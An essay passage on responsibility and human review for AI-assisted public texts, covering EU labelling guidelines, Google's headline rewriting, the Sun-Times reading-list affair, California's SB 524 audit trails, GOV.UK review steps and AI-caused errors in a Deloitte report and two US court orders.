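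Few people should be able to bypass the normal check. GitHub now lets organisations choose which people, teams and apps may dismiss a review (*Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets*, 2026). The invented agency could give the equivalent power to two managers and count how often they use it. If they declare a tenth of all changes urgent, the ordinary process is probably too slow and staff are using the urgent route to avoid it.

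### Rewriting by outside platforms

Publishers can compare hashes only on systems they control. In March 2026 Google was testing AI-written headlines in its search results. It had previously shortened publishers' headlines or chosen among the versions they supplied. Arora (2026), in *Google is rewriting headlines in Search using AI*, describes a new headline that used wording not found in the original article.

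Tech Times' *Google Expands AI-Generated Headlines From Discover to Search* (2026) describes another example, in which a critical article about an AI tool for cheating appeared in search results as "'Cheat on everything' AI tool", which could pass for an advertisement. As with the invented grant summary, the remaining words were accurate, but the omissions caused harm.

Google called the test "small and narrow" and said it wanted titles to match users' searches. It also said a permanent feature might not rely on generative AI in the same way. Publishers were still unhappy. Columbia Journalism Review's *The identity crisis coming for news SEO* (2026) quotes the cofounder of a newsletter about search, who observed a growing feeling in the industry that Google is a competitor rather than a partner. The test was not limited to news sites, so it could have affected a page about a heating grant.

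Paragraph 136 doesn't specify who has to make the later change. On a literal reading, a publisher could lose its exception because a search engine rewrote a headline. That would be strange, since the duty to label falls on whoever decides to use the AI system. The Commission's guidelines also treat very large platforms and search engines as deployers when they use AI under their own authority and for their own professional purposes. The better reading is that Google would be responsible for the headlines it rewrites and the publisher for the page.

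Even then, Google might not have to label them, though no court has settled the question. A search company could argue that a title generated for one person's query is like a chatbot's news summary for a single user, which falls outside the rule. That argument would be much weaker for a title that thousands of people see.

The final guidelines "strongly" encourage platforms that only pass text on to preserve AI labels, while the draft only encouraged them to. Publishers should also take proportionate steps to keep their labels visible, for instance through contracts with distributors. Stephenson Harwood recommends reviewing these contracts so that the duty to label falls on whoever makes the decisions. A partner can still reword the text while preserving the label, so the invented agency's contract with a news app should also prohibit rewording or require the app to return any new wording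 for approval.

The agency can't get such a contract for ordinary search results, but it can write titles that are less likely to lose their meaning when shortened. "Heating grants for owners and tenants" is short enough to need no cutting and names both groups. A title such as "Heating grants: who can apply, including some tenants" would lose its most important words first.

The agency can also search Google for its most important pages and compare the displayed titles with the approved ones. Checking 20 pages once a month, at three minutes each, would take an hour. Because Google may adapt a title to each query, finding no bad titles would not prove that every reader had seen a good one.

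## Assigning and recording responsibility

If the invented agency finds a search title that hides the tenants' exception, it needs to work out who could have prevented the error. Six parties contribute to most AI-edited texts, although in a small office one person may fill several of these roles.

### From request to publication

| Role | What they can know | What they can change | What they should answer for |
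|---|---|---|---|
| Requester, who asks for the text | Its purpose, readers and deadline | The deadline, the length and whether to use AI | A workable brief and enough time |
| Tool supplier | How the tool behaves in general, but rarely what the text ought to say | The model, its default settings and its updates | Honest information about the tool's limits, and notice of changes |
| Operator, who runs the tool | The draft, the instruction and the output | The instruction, and which output goes forward | Using the tool as the organisation permits, and passing on the original draft |
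| Reviewer | The subject, and whatever sources they receive | The wording, and whether to recommend approval | A careful check of one version |
| Approver | What the reviewer found and what remains in dispute | Whether and when the text goes out | The decision to publish |
| Publisher | Complaints, workloads and catch rates across all its texts | Staffing, tools, contracts and rules | The published text, to readers and in law |

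The person with the most knowledge often has little power to act. In the invented case, the colleague knows the scheme well but can't move the deadline or replace the translation tool. The tool's supplier can replace the model overnight with one that treats conditional clauses differently, but has never seen the grant regulations. Article 50 of the AI Act requires the supplier to mark the tool's output, but not to ensure that the text is accurate.

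It seems fair to hold each party responsible for what it could have known and changed. A supplier that knew of a fault in its translations should answer for hiding it. If the supplier disclosed the fault and the agency still let translations go live automatically, the agency should answer for that choice.

### Editorial responsibility in EU law

The European Commission takes a simpler view, because a reader needs one party to complain to. Under paragraph 138 of its guidelines, whoever holds editorial responsibility answers for both the human review and the publication. The hypothetical agency therefore remains responsible for a poor review even if it delegated the work. The agency, not the colleague, would also pay any fine for a missing label.

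Paragraph 140 compares this with the European Media Freedom Act, the EU media law that defines editorial responsibility as effective control. Under that law, a person can hold editorial responsibility without being liable under national law, so different parties can be responsible under the two definitions. At a newspaper, the editor-in-chief may choose the articles while the company is legally liable for them. The Commission wants the AI Act's term read in line with media law but calls it a distinct concept, and one of its examples also puts the editor-in-chief in control and makes the publishing company responsible.

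Naming a junior employee as editorially responsible on an internal form probably doesn't transfer the organisation's legal responsibility to them if they couldn't have stopped the publication.

The guidelines also advise publishing the identity and contact details of the responsible person, organisation or function somewhere easy to find, such as a website's terms and conditions or a printed publication's colophon. Signatories of the code by Bontcheva and colleagues commit to publishing the contact details, which can also be those of a function. The invented agency could therefore name itself as the responsible party and give a monitored address for its head of web publishing, without exposing the colleague to angry applicants.

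### The summer reading list

The Chicago Sun-Times's "Heat Index" supplement of May 2025 passed through several organisations before it reached readers. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, put it together for the syndicator King Features in February, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025). The Inquirer printed it on 15 May and the Sun-Times three days later. Apparently nobody looked up the books on its summer reading list during those three months or so. WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* reports that only five of the 15 existed.

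| Who | What they checked | What they changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Buscaglia | He didn't verify the AI's list, though he said he usually would | He apologised publicly and lost the work |
| King Features | Unknown, though it had a policy against AI-created content | It dropped Buscaglia |
| Sun-Times circulation department | It chose the supplement but didn't send the pages to editors | Licensed content must now go to a standards team |
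| Sun-Times chief executive | She approved the continued use of such supplements without investigating them closely | She published an account of what went wrong, including her own part |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | Its newsroom had no part in editing the supplement | It withdrew the digital edition and began looking for better ways to vet supplements |

Each organisation relied on a check that it assumed someone else had made. 404 Media quotes the Sun-Times's owner as saying it had "falsely made the assumption" that a newspaper publisher's supplement would have had an editorial process. King Features had a strict policy against AI content, but a ban is a weak check if it depends on freelancers admitting to a breach. Bauder (2025) reported in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* that it was unclear who at King Features was responsible for editing Buscaglia's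 work.

Mariotti's *WHY DID NO ONE AT THE CHICAGO SUN-TIMES READ A FAKE, AI-CREATED* quotes an apology in which the chief executive, Melissa Bell, wrote that the circulation department had packaged the supplement under the paper's banner without saying that an outside company had produced it. According to Capitol Fax's *Sun-Times in AI flap* (2025), the newsroom union said its members, who were the people best able to catch the invented books, hadn't known about the section.

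Telander reports in *What the Sun-Times’ AI blunder says about the future of journalism* that Bell also admitted she had "quickly approved" continuing the supplements when she was a new chief executive. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* reports that she counted this among five human mistakes behind the affair. Under the paper's new policy, the standards team and newsroom editors together review licensed content, which must state its source and must not look like the newsroom's own work.

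The Sun-Times's remedy is better than the one King Features announced because it adds a reader who can reject the text. Dropping one freelancer does not stop the next from submitting an unchecked list. King Features may also have tightened its editing, but it declined to answer Ragan's questions about its policy.

### Blame without control

*A modest defense of Marco Buscaglia* (2025), an essay on the affair, argues that many people made equally bad choices but that Buscaglia was probably the only one to suffer real consequences. It blames an industry that asks writers for more content with fewer resources.

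*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a related injustice. It compares some human operators to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest person, who had limited control over what happened.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and early news coverage blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running. The operators did make the accident worse, but they were acting on bad information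 in a plant that other people had designed and run badly.

A reviewer who receives an AI-edited page without the original draft is in a similar position. Elish's account of autopilots fits publishing even more closely. Under the American certification standards she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot is considered at fault. An organisation does much the same if it declares an AI tool safe "provided that a human reviews the output", because every published error then counts as a failure of review, however many errors the tool makes.

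Elish doesn't think a crumple zone forms after every accident. The Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the blame fell on its manufacturer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. Elish expects crumple zones to form mostly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised event, which is a good reason for an organisation not to blame anyone on the first day.

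Buscaglia only partly fits the idea. He chose to use the AI and could have looked up 15 titles in well under an hour, so he had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. It was fair to hold him responsible for the list, but not to treat his dismissal as the end of the matter, since he had no say in whether either newspaper read what it bought. Tony Elkins, who teaches at the journalism institute Poynter, told its newsletter writer Tom Jones that the affair looked like both a human failure by the freelancer and an organisational failure.

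In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues that most research shows people can't reliably oversee algorithms. He argues that policies that assume otherwise make matters worse, because they reassure the public that a flawed system is safe and move accountability from the agency leaders who chose the system to frontline staff who have little power over it.

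One of Green's examples is a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consider a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending at sentencing, as long as they kept their own discretion. Green considers this discretion a weak safeguard because judges often depart from such estimates in punitive and racially biased ways. If leaders don't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections, Green thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

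Much of this evidence concerns predictions and judgements about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can look up. Green's pessimism about catching errors probably applies less to text that a reviewer can compare with a source, as the transcriptionists did with doctors' recordings, but the argument about accountability applies just as well. If the invented agency's translation tool keeps dropping conditions, the managers should replace it or switch it off before asking the colleague to read more carefully.

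### The case for holding someone to account

Spreading responsibility too widely can leave nobody feeling responsible. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands", in which the number of people involved obscures what the key individuals did. A publisher can also avoid responsibility by blaming its software. Bell refused to do so, writing that people, not AI, had submitted the stories, sent them to partners and printed them. A complicated chart of shared responsibility won't help a tenant who misses a grant and needs an answer from someone who can correct the page.

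The other argument for personal responsibility is that people take more care when they will have to explain a decision. This is plausible, but the evidence from text review is mixed. Writing down reasons helped students in Tao and colleagues' experiment reject flawed suggestions, but the experiment didn't test the effect of being named. People in Hazra and colleagues' study felt more accountable when they knew an abstract's source, but knowing it hardly changed how much they edited AI-written abstracts. Feeling responsible may make little difference if a reviewer lacks the time or the sources to act on it.

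The publisher should answer to the public for the text, and the reviewer should answer to the publisher for a defined task. The task should be one the reviewer can do, with a specified version to check, the sources to check it against, enough time, and the right to refuse. If the organisation doesn't supply the sources or the time, the manager who set those conditions answers for the consequences. An approver who publishes over a reviewer's objection takes responsibility for that decision.

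Suppose the example page is published without the tenants' exception. If the colleague had the regulations, the official's draft and an hour to review it, but marked the exception as present without checking, the colleague should explain why. If the colleague had ten minutes and said that wasn't enough, the head of unit should explain the omission. If an automatic tool cut the exception after sign-off, whoever allowed the tool to publish unchecked should explain it. In all three cases, the agency apologises to the tenant and corrects the page under its own name.

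Reviewers could abuse this by protesting about every page. But an agency that has timed careful reviews will know whether 50 minutes was too short, and if most reviewers object, their managers should probably believe them.

### What an audit trail should contain

The agency can separate these three cases only if it has kept records. Columbia Journalism Review describes a dispute over an AI-assisted article from the American newspaper chain McClatchy. After someone noticed an error, the publisher removed a line without issuing a correction, which appeared to break its own policy. A McClatchy executive said that journalists had reviewed the article and confirmed it was factual before publication, and that an editor later changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. An outsider can't tell from this account whether the reviewers missed a mistake or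 the editor only removed an ambiguity. The earlier version, with a note of what the reviewers checked and why the editor made the change, would probably show which happened.

An audit trail is the record of a text's versions, tools, edits, reviewers and approvals. The audit trail for the invented grant page could look like this.

| Field | Invented entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
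| Versions | The official's draft, the AI version and the corrected version | Where an error entered |
| Tool and instruction | The tool's name and model version, and "Rewrite in plain language" | Whether staff used the tool as permitted, and which other pages may have the same fault |
| Edits accepted or reversed | Five passages restored, the reference to studies deleted, the opening rewritten | Who chose the final wording |
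| Sources checked | The grant regulations, with a paragraph number for each of the 26 facts | What the reviewer compared the text with |
| Reviewer | Name and role, 60 minutes allotted, no objections | Who checked the text, and whether they had the means |
| Approver | The head of unit | Who decided to publish |
| Hash and time | The approved text's hash, 14:10 on 3 March | Whether readers saw the approved text |

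The allotted time and the objections matter because an audit trail can itself create a crumple zone. If the log has the colleague's name on every page but doesn't mention the ten-minute limit, the colleague will look careless whenever something goes wrong.

People should be able to add entries but not alter old ones. The agency should also keep a copy outside the web team's control, since someone who can change a page could otherwise change its history too.

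Even a complete record doesn't prove that the checking was done. An entry under "sources checked" is only the reviewer's word, and a lazy reviewer can copy paragraph numbers from last year's list. Planting errors in drafts and seeing whether reviewers catch them is a better test of whether the checking works.

### California's rule for police reports

California has gone much further than the EU code in recording individual reviews, though for police reports. Some police forces use software that drafts reports from body camera audio. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524, which covers such reports, on 10 October 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663* shows the section as updated on 1 January 2026.

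The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 524* requires every law enforcement agency to have a policy on reports written fully or partly by AI. Such a report must name the AI program and disclose its use. The officer who prepared it must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. The agency must keep the first draft, meaning the initial text that AI produced alone, and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the official report. The audit trail must identify at least the AI's user and any video or audio used in the report.

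| | EU code, for signatories outside regulated media that rely on review | California's SB 524 |
|---|---|---|
| Text covered | Published text on matters of public interest | Police reports written with AI |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding |
| Record of each review | None required | A signature verifying the facts |
| AI draft | No duty to keep it | Kept as long as the official report |
| Other records | A policy that describes staff and procedures | Who used the AI, and the recordings it drew on |
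| Disclosure after human review | Not required | Required |

The first draft is valuable because a reader can compare it with the signed report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) recounts a healthcare worker's testimony about an AI system that described a patient with HIV as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard. If only the final document were kept, nobody could tell whether a person or the software had made that mistake. The digital-rights group EFF supported the bill partly because the draft should make it easier to see which parts of a report came from the AI and which from the officer.

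The original version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025) would have required agencies to keep every draft before the final one, and the software to keep every change and identify whoever made it. The Assembly narrowed the audit trail, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 524* (2025). The minimum records required by the final version still show how the signed report differs from the AI's first draft. But if an officer and a supervisor both edited the report, or the officer ran the AI again, those records may not show who or what introduced a particular sentence. They also don't include the instruction given to the AI.

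The final law also improved on the original bill by moving the duty to maintain the audit trail from "the program" to the agency, which a court or legislature can hold to account.

The signature carries the risk that Elish describes. It is reasonable to ask an officer who was at the scene to sign, because the officer can judge most of the draft and check the rest against the recording. But neither the chief who bought the software nor its supplier signs anything. If the drafts regularly contain invented details and officers have five minutes to check them, the signatures will identify the officers but not the people who made the errors likely.

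### Evidence, privacy and workload

The Peace Officers Research Association of California, which opposed the bill, said that lawyers could use the disclosure to discredit sound reports, and that managers might mistake a record-keeping error for deliberate misconduct. It also objected to the cost of labour, training and storage. The bill's sponsor, the California Public Defenders Association, replied that a leading program could already produce the records if its settings were changed. Legislative staff thought the total cost might exceed $150,000 across about 600 agencies. That is only about $250 each, though the estimate covered policies and compliant tools and may leave out much of the officers' time.

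Storage would cost most publishers very little. A 1,200-word page takes roughly seven kilobytes as plain text, so five versions of each of the invented agency's 200 monthly pages would need about seven megabytes. Publishing software can record the versions, tool, hash and time automatically, and the reviewer has already produced the fact list. If the remaining fields took a minute per page, they would add about three hours and 20 minutes a month to 200 hours of review.

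Privacy is a harder problem. California's law restricts suppliers from sharing or selling what police give them, but it has a wide exception that lets them access the data for "accuracy improvement, or system refinement". A publisher's audit trail can also contain personal information, such as an applicant's email that an official pasted into an instruction. It also keeps a detailed record of staff, including the time and outcome of every review. The agency should remove applicants' details, limit who can search by reviewer, and delete the records once the page is offline and people can no longer challenge decisions based on it.

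Journalists need stronger protection for their confidential sources. A newspaper could record that a reporter confirmed a claim with two people and that an editor knows who they are, while the names stay in the reporter's protected notes. The record is then weaker evidence, because an outsider has to trust the editor. That is a reasonable tradeoff when a source could lose a job or go to prison.

Police reports justify more detailed records than most web pages because prosecutors may rely on the reports when deciding whether to charge someone. A notice about a new office needs only a record of the version, the reviewer and the date. The invented grant page falls in between, but the agency should keep the full record for it because an error could cost a family €6,000.

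## Running review in public-sector publishing

A reader who doubts a newspaper's account of the invented heating grant can check the agency's page, but a tenant misled by that page has no better source and will probably act on it. The Scottish Government warns its content staff that wrong or outdated information can cause people to lose time, opportunities and benefits.

A mistake on the page doesn't change the law. If the invented page omits the regulations' 14-day limit after a breakdown, the agency may still have to refuse a late applicant who followed the page exactly. Some legal systems protect people who relied on a clear official promise, but a family that needs a new boiler can't count on that protection.

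Public bodies also have less freedom than most companies to delete their working papers. According to the NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and recordkeeping*, any record a New South Wales public office creates in the course of government business is a State record, whether a person or an AI system made it. The office must keep it complete and safe from tampering, and may dispose of it only as the law allows. An office may therefore have to keep a poor AI draft long after someone has corrected it, and a freedom-of-information request could make the draft public.

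Several people usually share control over the wording. In the Australian Public Service, a subject expert checks accuracy and legal requirements, a communications lead checks that the message matches the agency's other channels, and a writer checks readability, according to APS Professions' *Check and revise content*. High-profile content then goes to a senior approver with a brief that lists the earlier checks.

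The brief is a good idea, but it can mislead the approver even when it is accurate. Suppose an expert at the invented agency confirms "You must apply before work starts", and a communications lead later changes it to "Remember to apply early" to suit a campaign. The brief would correctly list both checks, even though the expert never saw the new sentence.

### How GOV.UK checks a page

About 3,000 people across the British government publish on GOV.UK, according to the Government Digital Service (GDS)'s *Launching GOV.UK's new content and publishing guidance* (2026). GDS writes the "mainstream" pages, which most citizens and businesses use. Departments publish specialist guidance and news through a system called Whitehall Publisher.

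GDS set out the process for mainstream pages in 2017, before generative AI, so the last column of this table shows where an AI tool could fit, not where GDS uses one.

| Step | Who does it | What an AI tool could change |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The department's content designer | The description of the new rule |
| Drafting | A GDS content designer, after talking to another | The whole page |
| Internal review | An experienced content designer who hasn't worked on the page | Small fixes during the review |
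| Fact check, if needed | The department's subject experts | The experts' comments, when someone merges them into one message |
| Correction | GDS | The corrected sentences and their neighbours |
| Another internal review, if facts changed | GDS | Small fixes just before publication |

The internal review is the "second pair of eyes" check, which staff call 2i. Government Digital Service's *Editorial reviews and mainstream content* (2013) describes how it worked in the site's early days. The reviewer compared the update with the original request, then read the whole page even if only a few words had changed, because one change can make another passage wrong. The reviewer also considered whether the page now contradicted or duplicated others. They made and noted small adjustments themselves, but sent the page back if it needed more.

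A reviewer could see 50 or more items a day, which leaves at most nine minutes for each in a working day of seven and a half hours. Many items were small corrections, but nine minutes is too short to check the facts on a page as long as the invented grant page. GOV.UK instead relied on the department's experts for that.

*Fact checking content on GOV.UK*, from the Government Digital Service (GDS), tells experts to explain what is wrong, why, and where it is, as in "the fee is £150, not £130", and not to send rewritten text. GDS will not paste in a department's wording even if the department has signed it off. This division of labour is sensible because the expert has the final say on facts such as the fee, while the content designer can keep clear sentences from being turned back into the language of the regulations.

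Experts may comment only on the content that has changed, and must raise any other error in a new request. This keeps a small update from growing into a full rewrite. But it leaves the 2i reviewer, who may not know the subject, to read the whole page and notice if a new rule makes an unchanged paragraph false.

Expert review is harder after an AI rewrite because every sentence has changed. The department sends its experts instructions and a link to the changed page, but the guidance doesn't mention sending the old text. An expert who receives only the new page could easily miss a condition that the tool dropped.

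Corrections are another weak point, because the expert isn't required to see the final wording. On a departmental page, the content designer makes the expert's corrections, then sends the page to a teammate, who checks it against the style guide and publishes it. On a mainstream page, the corrected text goes back to GDS's own reviewers. If the designer asked an AI tool to apply the corrections and it reworded a neighbouring sentence, the last people to read the page might not know enough to object.

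Departments follow similar steps today. According to Government Digital Service's *Send standard content types for review*, the author notes who asked for the change and why, then submits the draft "for 2nd eyes". The reviewer either publishes it or rejects it with written reasons. Government Digital Service's *Review standard content types* limits titles to 65 characters and summaries to 140. Authors will be tempted to have AI shorten their text to fit, which could easily remove exceptions. The invented grant summary that mentions "some tenants" would already fit.

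Drafting has also outpaced review at GOV.UK. When it had two reviewers for about ten content designers, a change took a day or two to appear. As the number of designers grew to about 30, the wait for non-urgent changes reached around two weeks, according to *Iterating on the GOV.UK content review process*. Designers had begun to submit work they were unsure about, and pages went back and forth several times. GDS responded in 2016 by testing an earlier editing stage to make the final check quicker. An AI tool that triples the number of drafts could cause the same queue even if the number of writers stays the same.

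### What British and Australian guidance requires

Official guidance on AI in both countries requires human oversight but is vague about what the person must do. Government Communications' *Generative AI policy* covers the British government's communicators. For fixed content such as press releases and posters, it requires oversight by the content's creators and the lead responsible for the activity. The *AI Playbook* (UK Government, 2025), written for the whole public sector, requires people to validate any high-risk decision that AI has influenced. The UK Government's *AI Playbook Posters* adds that a "trained and qualified person" should review a tool's outputs.

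In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* applies to all federal government personnel, including contractors and consultants, but only when they use public tools, such as the ordinary version of ChatGPT. The Department of Finance's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Guidance* applies to that department's staff. It has versions dated March and April 2026 and is public because the department released it under freedom-of-information law, as IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* reports.

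| Guidance | Who must check AI-assisted text | When to disclose AI use | Changes after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK communications policy | The communicators and the lead for the activity | When this supports a campaign's key messages, and whenever the public is dealing with an AI service | No rule on renewed approval |
| UK AI Playbook | People validate high-risk decisions | For automated replies, and for algorithmic tools used in decisions | Its principles cover monitoring the tool, not the approved text |
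| Australian guidance on public tools | Whoever creates, shares or uses the content | Its three principles contain no specific duty | Its principles don't cover them |
| Australian Finance guidance | A staff member, or a subject expert in some cases | Depends on the use and the review | Covered only by implication |

Under British communications policy, Government Communications undertakes to declare most uses of AI "when doing so supports the key messages of a campaign". This is a strange test for disclosure because it depends on what suits the government, not on what the reader needs to know. The UK Government's earlier *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* was stricter and asked officials who used a tool's output, even with minor alterations, to cite the tool in a footnote.

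Under the Department of Finance's rules, as under the EU's, human review can remove the need to disclose AI use. Staff need not disclose routine drafting or summarising if a colleague reviews and approves the final content. But the department also requires disclosure if readers could reasonably mistake the content for human work, as they could with almost any competent AI text. A reviewed summary of a minister's visit seems to fall under both rules. The guidance leaves staff to use "sound judgment", so two careful officials could reach opposite conclusions.

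A public body can both disclose its use of AI and review the result, as Australia's National Artificial Intelligence Centre did with *Being clear about AI-generated content* (2025), a guide for businesses. A two-sentence note in the guide states that its authors had AI assistance and that the team kept "full review and editorial control". The note would be more useful if it also recorded whether anyone had compared the guide's claims with their sources.

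Changes after approval get the least attention. Finance's wording comes closest to a rule, because its exemption requires someone to have approved the *final* content. If an AI tool shortens a summary afterwards, nobody has approved the version that readers see. The British communications policy prohibits altering existing digital content in a way that removes or replaces its original meaning, but it doesn't specify who should check for this. DfE's instruction to recheck accuracy when content changes during publishing wasn't written about AI, but it is more practical than any of the AI guidance.

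### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system behind its penalties for jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a law professor, Lisa Burton Crawford, with a book she hadn't written.

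The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Rudge had found up to 20 errors. The errors included references to work that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Rudge considered the quotation especially serious because it misstated the law to a government that would rely on the report.

The department put a corrected version online on 3 October. This version disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the original had not mentioned. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed.

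The statement that nothing important has changed may be true, but it isn't very reassuring, because readers can't tell from it whether the recommendations depended on the false references. If they did, someone should have examined the recommendations again, and if not, the references were there only to make the report look well supported.

Deloitte's fact-check failed, and the department accepted and published the report without catching the errors. The original listed about 140 references. Spending two minutes looking up each one would have taken less than five hours, very little for a contract of that size. A public body should do at least this much before publishing text it has bought, because readers will assume the text has official backing. British policy keeps suppliers responsible for their own use of AI, but such a rule wouldn't have warned readers that the quotation was false.

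The Digital Transformation Agency published its staff guidance ten days after the corrected report appeared. The guidance would not have suited this case well, because it refers staff with non-public tools to their agency's own rules. Deloitte's tool was non-public, since it ran in the department's own Microsoft cloud account. Where a tool runs matters for confidentiality, but a false reference does the same harm whichever system produced it.

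### Two American court orders

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew or replaced rulings that contained serious errors. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers pointed out that his opinion contained quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited and misstated the outcomes of some of them. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named parties who weren't involved in the case and quoted words that weren't in the law.

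Both judges explained the errors in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, who published the letters that October. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, against the rules of his chambers and the law school. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order from public information in the case file. In each case, a draft reached the public court record before the chambers' usual review.

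These errors got through because the human review never took place, not because a reviewer missed them. The sign-off and publication process failed because it let someone file a draft that the judge had not approved in its final form. A better AI tool would have made the drafts less embarrassing, but the courts would still have issued unreviewed rulings.

Neals had told his staff in person not to use generative AI for research or drafting, and he now put the ban in writing. Wingate began having a second law clerk independently review every draft and required staff to attach printed copies of all cited cases.

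Wingate's remedy is stronger because it gives the reviewer the sources, and a clerk who has to print each case will find out if one doesn't exist. A written ban is clearer than a spoken one but still depends on the intern obeying it. Attaching cases wouldn't stop someone from filing an early draft by mistake. To prevent that, the filing system would have to reject any document that didn't match the version the judge approved.

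Wingate also replaced his faulty order with a corrected one and removed the original from the public record. Stopping people from relying on a mistaken order is reasonable, but removing it also prevents the public from seeing what the court first decided and why it changed. A court or agency can avoid both problems by keeping the old version available with a clear notice that it no longer applies.

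### A workflow for the heating-grant page

The invented agency could combine GOV.UK's division of labour with a final check by someone who knows the scheme. The head of unit, as policy owner, would answer for the facts, and an editor would answer for the wording. Neither could publish the page alone.

1. The policy owner's team gives the editor the fact list and the regulations behind it.
2. The editor has the AI tool rewrite the official's draft once, then improves the result by hand.
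3. The web system freezes that version. The colleague who knows the scheme carries out the full review while the agency's lawyer reads the same version.
4. Both comment as GOV.UK's experts do, by identifying what is wrong, where and why.
5. The editor corrects the text by hand, and the colleague checks a diff of the corrections.
6. The policy owner and the editor approve the same version, and the version lock stops any other text from going out.

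Step 5 ensures that the expert sees the corrected wording, which GOV.UK's process does not guarantee. The title, the summary and each translation need separate approval. A communications officer who wants a livelier sentence has to ask for it before step 3.

The two approvals should cover different things, or each person may assume that the other has checked. The policy owner confirms that the colleague has accounted for every entry on the fact list. The editor confirms that an applicant could follow the page and that nobody has changed it since the last check.

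Suppose the editor wants "Ask your landlord for a letter", but the lawyer prefers "obtain the landlord's prior written consent". The editor can choose plainer words if they keep every condition. The editor's version drops two, because a letter might refuse consent or arrive after the work has started. "Get your landlord's written agreement before work starts" is plain and keeps both. If the editor and lawyer still disagree, the policy owner decides and records the reason.

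The agency mainly gives up speed. The work might take less than three hours, but reviewers don't respond immediately. If the colleague, the lawyer and the head of unit each take two working days to respond, asking them in turn takes six days. Having the colleague and the lawyer read at the same time cuts this to four. The agency also gives up summaries that update themselves, and it can't quickly reword the page to suit a minister's speech. These losses are small for a grant that will run for a year.

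### Urgent warnings

An hour-long review would be dangerous in a storm. If high winds will arrive in 90 minutes, the review uses up two-thirds of the time people have to get home. But a warning with the wrong district or time can also put people in danger.

On GOV.UK, an editor can "force publish" their own draft of an ordinary page without a review if the matter is urgent and no other editor is available, according to Government Digital Service's *Publish standard content types*. The editor has to give a reason, and Whitehall Publisher flags the page as "not reviewed" until another editor approves it. The flag shows colleagues that the page still needs a review. But readers act on the page before anyone else has checked it, which is a serious weakness when it gives urgent safety advice, such as whether to evacuate.

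For storms and similar dangers, a public body can carry out most of the review months in advance. In an invented example, a civil-protection office prepares a template with a weather scientist, an emergency planner and an editor:

> Storm warning. Area: [district]. From: [time and date]. Until: [time and date]. Stay indoors and keep away from windows. Next update: [time].

The office reviews the fixed sentences as carefully as the grant page, tests them on members of the public and approves them. When a storm approaches, a duty officer with authority to publish chooses the template and fills in the district and times from the forecasters' bulletin. Software checks that the district exists and that the end time is after the start time. The officer then reads the details back to the forecaster by phone. This takes about a minute because there are only four.

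No AI tool rewrites the message. Competent translators prepare the fixed sentences in other languages beforehand, and only the district and the times change on the day. The template lists the district after a label instead of inside a sentence because in many languages the ending of a place name depends on its position. Otherwise, the software could produce ungrammatical warnings, or someone might be tempted to have AI correct them.

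The office also needs templates for extending, correcting and cancelling a warning. Each warning should expire automatically at its stated end unless the officer extends it, since people who see outdated warnings learn to ignore new ones. The next morning, another person compares the published warning with the bulletin and records any error. This check comes too late to help anyone who was out in the storm, but it may reveal a confusing form or a district that officers often select by mistake.

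On GOV.UK, new content goes live straight away, updates to existing pages can take up to five minutes, and scheduled content needs at least 30 minutes' notice. Subscribers can choose daily or weekly emails, so some would learn of a storm after it had passed. A warning therefore needs faster channels, such as messages to phones in the area, and each should carry the full approved text.

Templates leave out details such as which bridge is closed or whether a flood has contaminated the water supply. The duty officer may have to add a sentence by hand, with the same phone check as an urgent correction, and accept a higher risk of error. The office also depends heavily on one person choosing the right template under pressure, so regular practice is essential. These risks are acceptable in an emergency because delay is more dangerous, but not for a grant page, so a department shouldn't let staff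 use the emergency route to meet a press deadline.

### Who owns a page after publication

A page that was correct when someone approved it can become wrong without being edited. In early 2026, Google's AI overview showed people in the UK a cost of £40 by post, or £13 online, to set up a charity. The fee to incorporate a company had been £124 by post and £100 online since 1 February. Di Tunno and Starr (2026), in *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, explain that the main GOV.UK page was up to date, but the AI tool had used a neglected page that happened to mention charities.

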